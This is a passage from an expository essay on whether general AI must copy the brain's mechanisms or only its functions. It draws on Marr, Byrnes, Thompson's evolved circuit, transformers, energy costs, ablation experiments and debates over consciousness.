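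The philosopher Rosa Cao objects that a complex function may leave little choice of material. Almost anything can be made to add two numbers, but if "what a neuron does" includes its timing to the millisecond, its response to dozens of neuromodulators and its ability to repair itself, hardly anything except a neuron could do it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats functional similarity as a matter of degree, so whether another material can perform the same function depends on how coarse a description will do. A generally intelligent machine has to solve the problems that a person can solve, but its parts need not match a person's neurons one by one. Cao's objection is therefore stronger against copying a particular mind than against building a capable one.

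Aeroplanes are the standard example of a function without its original mechanism. Marr himself wrote that nobody could understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing's area and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. Nothing in the equation refers to feathers or muscles, so a wing of wood and cloth can do the job. The Wright brothers did borrow from birds, but what they took was a principle. They saw that birds keep their balance by twisting their wing tips, and twisted their own aeroplane's wings with cables.

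No equation like this exists for intelligence, so AI engineers can't calculate which properties of a brain matter. This seriously weakens the comparison. However, measurement can make up for an incomplete theory as long as there is something to measure. The Wrights distrusted the published figures for lift and tested up to 200 model wings in a wind tunnel.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues applied Marr's levels to AI in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They recommended borrowing from the top two levels, and contrasted this with Blue Brain's attempt to reproduce the details of circuits. They treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement. They argued that neuroscience can suggest new algorithms. It can also support existing ones, because an algorithm that brains use is more likely to be a useful part of general intelligence.

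One of their examples is the penalty that Raghunathan and colleagues later used to limit forgetting. It imitates the way synapses become harder to change once they hold part of a learned skill. This involves lasting physical changes to the synapse in a brain, but software needs two extra numbers per weight.

Neuroscience mostly collects data about mechanisms, but the history of temporal-difference learning suggests that finding an algorithm to borrow need not require years of work at that level. Richard Sutton developed the general method from mathematics and earlier models of conditioned behaviour in animals, and published it in 1988. In 1997, nine years later, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons resembles the method's error signal.

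#### Useful functions and inscrutable circuits

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes the argument further in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). He accepts that brains probably do some useful things in ways that nobody will ever work out in practice. His example is a group of about thirty neurons that drives stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. But its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can write in "one line of Python".

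Byrnes generalises from this to any circuit that helps an animal survive by exploiting regularities in its surroundings. There should be an understandable account of what the circuit does and why it helps, and a programmer should be able to write code that does the same. He is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning, predicting and choosing actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks produce instincts, because an instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others without following any simple rule.

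He therefore expects human intelligence to be easier to explain than everything a microscopic worm's nervous system does for its survival. Human intelligence is a known list of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, but nobody has a list of all the adaptive things a worm does, some of which may matter only once in several generations.

Cochlear implants support the argument. The inner ear has about 3,500 of the hair cells that report sound to the brain, and an implant replaces them with roughly 12 to 24 electrodes. Many users can follow speech in a quiet room. Speech in noisy places and music remain difficult, so this coarse copy keeps the most useful part of hearing and loses some of the rest.

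Language models are a problem for Byrnes's general claim because they do many useful things that nobody can write ordinary code to do. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that access to every weight in ChatGPT has not brought a deep understanding of how it works. But the procedure that trained those weights is short and well understood, so Byrnes's argument is much stronger for learning algorithms than for what they learn. It would also be weaker if, as Zador believes, much of an animal's ability comes from inherited wiring, because evolution may have filled that wiring with details as hard to summarise as a model's weights.

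Byrnes called his confidence a gut feeling, and the outcome he had in mind was not today's transformers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he was still discussing why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to general intelligence.

#### What transformers do without

The success of transformers is the most direct evidence for copying function rather than mechanism, because they use a kind of operation that The Transmitter calls awkward at best for neurons. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by stored connection strengths, but a transformer's attention mechanism also multiplies activities by each other. It gives each word a "query" and a "key", both lists of numbers, and measures how relevant one word is to another by multiplying one word's query by the other's key item by item and adding the results.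 For example, a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

Unlike transformers, brains also keep track of time through activity that continues between inputs. A transformer receives only a label for each word's position, so it can't track how long anything takes. On its own, it can't wait ten seconds before answering, but engineers can let it run a short program that uses the computer's clock, which keeps time better than the brain's mechanism does.

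This evidence covers only what transformers can do. They still need far more text than any child hears, and most have fixed weights once training ends. Copying some mechanism from the brain might remove these limits. The evidence does show that a machine can reason and write software without resembling a brain in detail.

### The case for copying mechanism

Henry Markram argued for Blue Brain on the grounds that nobody knows which features of a neuron matter, so a modeller who simplifies at the start may discard something essential and never find out. He proposed to build an accurate model of the tissue first and then simplify it, checking at each stage that it still behaved the same way. He also expected a detailed model to bring together thousands of separate laboratory findings and to predict missing ones. Both expectations are reasonable, and the project partly met the second by predicting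 the positions of synapses from the shapes of cells.

The plan needs a working model that performs a task. Blue Brain reproduced patterns of activity in tissue but had no task to perform, so it had no ability that a simplification could destroy. The argument does show that early simplification is risky, but early detail is risky too, because it brings in parameters that nobody has measured, and wrong values can do as much damage as missing mechanisms.

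#### A circuit that used its silicon

Evolution gives a more specific reason to worry about missing details, because natural selection keeps any side effect that helps. A human designer would use a component for its intended purpose and try to suppress its side effects. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) showed how far evolution can exploit them.

Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells and no clock. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, whereas even the faster tone takes about 100,000 nanoseconds per cycle. A genome of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and where it got its inputs. Thompson used populations of 50 and tested every candidate on the real chip. After about 4,100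 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors.

To find which cells the circuit needed, Thompson then used a program that fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant value and kept each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet performance dropped when he fixed them. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Researchers later simulated the circuit digitally and also rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither copy worked.

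Evolutionary search can also use materials other than chips in this way. *Evolution in Materio* describes how Simon Harding and Julian Miller evolved signal filters that exploit interactions between molecules in liquid crystal. Neurons have many more side effects than a logic cell, and natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to use them. A model that keeps only spikes and synapses could therefore fail for the same reason as the digital simulation of Thompson's circuit.

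Byrnes uses the same experiment to support the opposite conclusion. The circuit's mechanism is bizarre, but its function is simple, and Thompson notes that the task would be trivial with a clock. A program only has to time one cycle and check whether it is longer than, say, 300,000 nanoseconds. Both readings are correct, because a faithful copy may need the physical details even if a replacement does not. Engineers can write the replacement only because they know exactly what the circuit is for, and they know much less about what most brain circuits are for.

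The circuit also evolved under conditions that encouraged it to depend on accidents, because every test took place in one corner of one chip, within a temperature range of about 10 °C. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same simple oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model. It ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%, so a circuit tuned to one chip may well fail on another. A genome, however, has to build a working brain in every individual, and no two brains have identical wiring. Selection will therefore tend to remove any dependence on the quirks of a single brain, though it can still use properties that all neurons share. Thompson planned to apply the same pressure by testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures.

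Behaviour that seems inscrutable may just not have been explained yet. Byrnes's examples of simple systems with unexplained behaviour also included the five-state busy beaver problem, which is about how long very small programs can run before they stop. An online collaboration solved it in 2024.

#### Growth and living cells

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, makes a similar argument about growth in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021). In his view, a genome does not describe the finished brain. The brain's wiring contains information that appears only during growth, and nobody can produce that wiring without going through the growth process.

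He compares this with Rule 110, a cellular automaton consisting of a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits in eight bits, yet Matthew Cook proved that such a row can carry out any computation, so no general formula can replace running it. There may likewise be no way to find out what a brain's growth rules produce without running them.

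That limits what anyone can predict from a genome, but engineers have other options. They can copy a result without repeating the process behind it, as Minnick and colleagues did when they simulated the wiring of an adult fly. They can also choose rules that allow shortcuts, such as HyperNEAT's, which calculate each connection from the positions of two neurons without any intermediate stages. Deep learning already depends on a long process with an unpredictable result, because nobody can write down a language model's weights without training it. Hiesinger's claim is most persuasive if the goal is a brain like ours. For other kinds of intelligence, it may only mean that some long process has to supply the information.

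In *Form, function, mind*, the biologist Stuart Newman (2023) argues that much of an embryo's shape comes from the physical properties of its tissue, not from a genetic program. Early animal tissue behaves like a liquid because its cells stick together but can still move past one another. It forms round drops, and cells that differ in stickiness separate into layers, as oil and water do. By contrast, he considers cell specialisation close to computation, because cells store revisable chemical marks on their DNA and call up sets of genes when they need them.

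If Newman is right, a gene regulatory network alone leaves out much of development. But the missing physics may be easy to summarise. Suppose two cells of type A stick together with strength 4, two of type B with strength 2, and an A to a B with strength 2.5. Two mixed pairs have a total strength of 5, while the same four cells rearranged into an A pair and a B pair have a total of 6, so the types tend to separate. A simulation of this needs only the three strengths and doesn't have to model molecules. Newman also speculates that brain tissue may be a new kind of matter whose inherent properties help to explain cognition.

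Learning also involves processes inside neurons. Activity switches genes on and off, and lasting memories depend on the production of new proteins. Linssen and Koene (2025) add evidence from genetics in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. Some of the genes whose role is known affect dopamine breakdown or cell repair.

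These findings show that molecular details influence how well a human brain works, but not that every intelligent system needs the same details. Some cell mechanisms solve problems that computers do not have. For example, a neuron must constantly replace worn-out proteins in its synapses to keep a memory, whereas a number in a computer's storage stays as it is. Other mechanisms may do something that software would benefit from, such as selecting which experiences to keep. Engineers could probably copy that selection without copying the proteins.

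#### Energy

The clearest advantage of brains is their energy efficiency. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the human brain uses about 20 watts, less than a millionth of the power the largest supercomputer uses. They list features of neurons that artificial networks generally lack, such as differences between individual cells, changes in synaptic strength that last only a fraction of a second, and activity in only a few cells at a time. They think some of these could make AI more efficient.

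Simulating those features on ordinary chips would have the opposite effect. At the efficiency of the data centre Epoch AI describes, each H100 accounts for about 1,600 watts. The power needed to match a brain then depends on how much computation the copy requires.

| Assumed computation for one human brain | H100s at peak speed | Power | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 1.6 kilowatts | 80 times |
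| Zanichelli and colleagues, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 16 megawatts | 800,000 times |

Chiel and colleagues cite a far higher estimate, based on figures from Blue Brain, that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces. More realistic software thus makes the energy problem worse. This is an argument for copying the mechanism in hardware, where a physical component does what a simulation has to calculate. Intel's Loihi 2 chip, for example, communicates through spikes, so parts that receive no spikes do little computation.

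Software can also get some of the saving by borrowing the principle of sparse activity without copying the brain's mechanism. If only 1% of 10,000 neurons are active, a program that skips the silent ones needs 1% of the multiplications for their outgoing connections. Large language models already use a coarse version of this. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

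Danyal Akarca takes his principles from the limits under which brains evolved. In Akarca's *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, he starts from a century-old idea of the anatomist Ramón y Cajal, that nervous systems economise on material, space and time. Akarca, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues had tested part of this in 2023 by giving every artificial neuron a position and charging the network for long connections. In simplified form, training reduced

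task error + γ Σ |wᵢⱼ|dᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is a connection's strength, dᵢⱼ its length and γ the price of wiring. A connection of strength 0.5 costs four times as much across four units of distance as across one. The trained networks split into modules and developed other features of real brains. The experiment reproduced an effect of physical limits with one extra term, although a brain-like layout is not in itself a gain in ability.

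Efficiency affects what general intelligence costs more than whether it is possible. Byrnes estimated that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on the minimum wage. That would be 200 kilowatts, or $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. By this measure, the first row of the table is already cheap, and the second would cost about $1,600 an hour.

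### Choosing the level by experiment

Experiments can test both sides' claims about which details matter. The basic method is ablation, which means removing a detail from a working system and measuring which abilities survive. Linssen and Koene propose a version for brain emulation, in which they would give each model a broad set of tests and look for the best performance within a given budget. They note that an earlier roadmap distinguished eleven levels of detail, from populations of neurons down to single molecules, and that there is no settled rule for how finely to divide even one neuron's branches.

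An ablation can disrupt an ability even when the removed detail isn't essential to it. Byrnes expects that removing the glia would disrupt many of the brain's computations, simply because neurons evolved alongside them, but that evolution would have found a similar circuit if glia had never existed. Researchers therefore need to remove the detail, let the system adapt, and test it again. If the ability returns, the system was using the detail but could do without it.

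Thompson ran a test of this kind when he loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. After 100 more generations there, the population again contained a perfect circuit. The earlier circuit had depended partly on its original patch of silicon, but evolution could solve the task without that patch.

His search for inactive cells also showed that testing details one at a time can miss their combined effect. Fixing any one of certain cells in a corner of the circuit made too little difference for the automatic test to detect, but fixing all of them was noticeably harmful. If each of seven details contributes 0.3 points and the test can detect only differences of 1 point, every detail looks dispensable on its own, although together they contribute 2.1 points. Two details can also back each other up, so that the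 ability fails only when both are removed. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 optional details allow 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of a model.

Rewired controls remove one detail, the choice of each neuron's partners. That choice clearly mattered to the simulated fly's search for odours, but only a second intervention, setting one signal by hand, showed that the wiring had helped mainly by keeping that signal up. A control is also informative only if nothing else changes with it. Medvid and colleagues compared grown networks with random ones, but the connection strengths differed as well as the wiring.

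Ablations of evolutionary methods have given clearer results. POET solved none of its hardest courses without transfers between courses, and the Darwin Gödel Machine hardly improved without its archive. Both features are ways of organising the search. Nobody has yet run an equally clean test on gene regulation or on growth from a single cell.

Engineers seeking general intelligence can start with the simplest system that performs well and add one biological detail at a time, since they have no complete, working brain model to strip down. They should keep a detail only if it helps more than using the same computation for a larger or longer-trained network. This method favours functionalist designs at first, because testing them takes few resources, but any mechanism can still get a fair test. It misses details that help only in combination, which is the situation Markram feared.

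### Intelligence and consciousness

Some of the most forceful arguments for copying biological mechanisms concern consciousness, meaning whether there is anything it feels like to be the system. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness may depend on being alive. He argues that a brain's basic task is to keep a living body within safe limits, and that this regulation extends to the metabolism of each cell. In a computer, the program is separate from the machine that runs it, but Seth doubts that a brain can be divided this way.

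Functionalists often reply with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person would behave as before, and it seems odd to suppose that their consciousness would fade along the way. Seth questions whether such parts are possible. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear waste from their own metabolism, so an exact replacement would need a metabolism too. This is Cao's objection again, and it has more force here because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a replacement must copy to preserve consciousness.

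Integrated information theory, which Farisco and colleagues also discuss, ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects within a system. The theory implies that a digital simulation of a brain could not be conscious, but that a chip with physical, neuron-like parts could be. It also implies that two machines could give the same answers to every question but differ in whether they feel anything.

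None of this limits what a machine can do. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and a chess move is just as good if it comes from a simulation. Intelligence is like chess, because what counts is whether the system solves the problem. Consciousness may be more like wetness. The philosopher John Searle, who named biological naturalism, observed that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. The Transmitter asks whether a supposedly conscious program would be frozen in one subjective state for a year if its computer ran at one step a year. Whatever the answer, the program would reach the same solutions, only much later.

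Biological naturalism would limit what a machine that copies only function can do only if some ability required consciousness. Farisco and colleagues suggest that artificial consciousness might help an AI understand other minds or anticipate the consequences of its actions. But software agents already plan long tasks and predict how their changes to a program will turn out, and nobody has established that they are conscious. The choice between function and mechanism matters more directly for ethics. If Seth is right, engineers can build a very capable machine with little risk that it suffers by copying only function, but they take on that risk if they copy the living mechanism.
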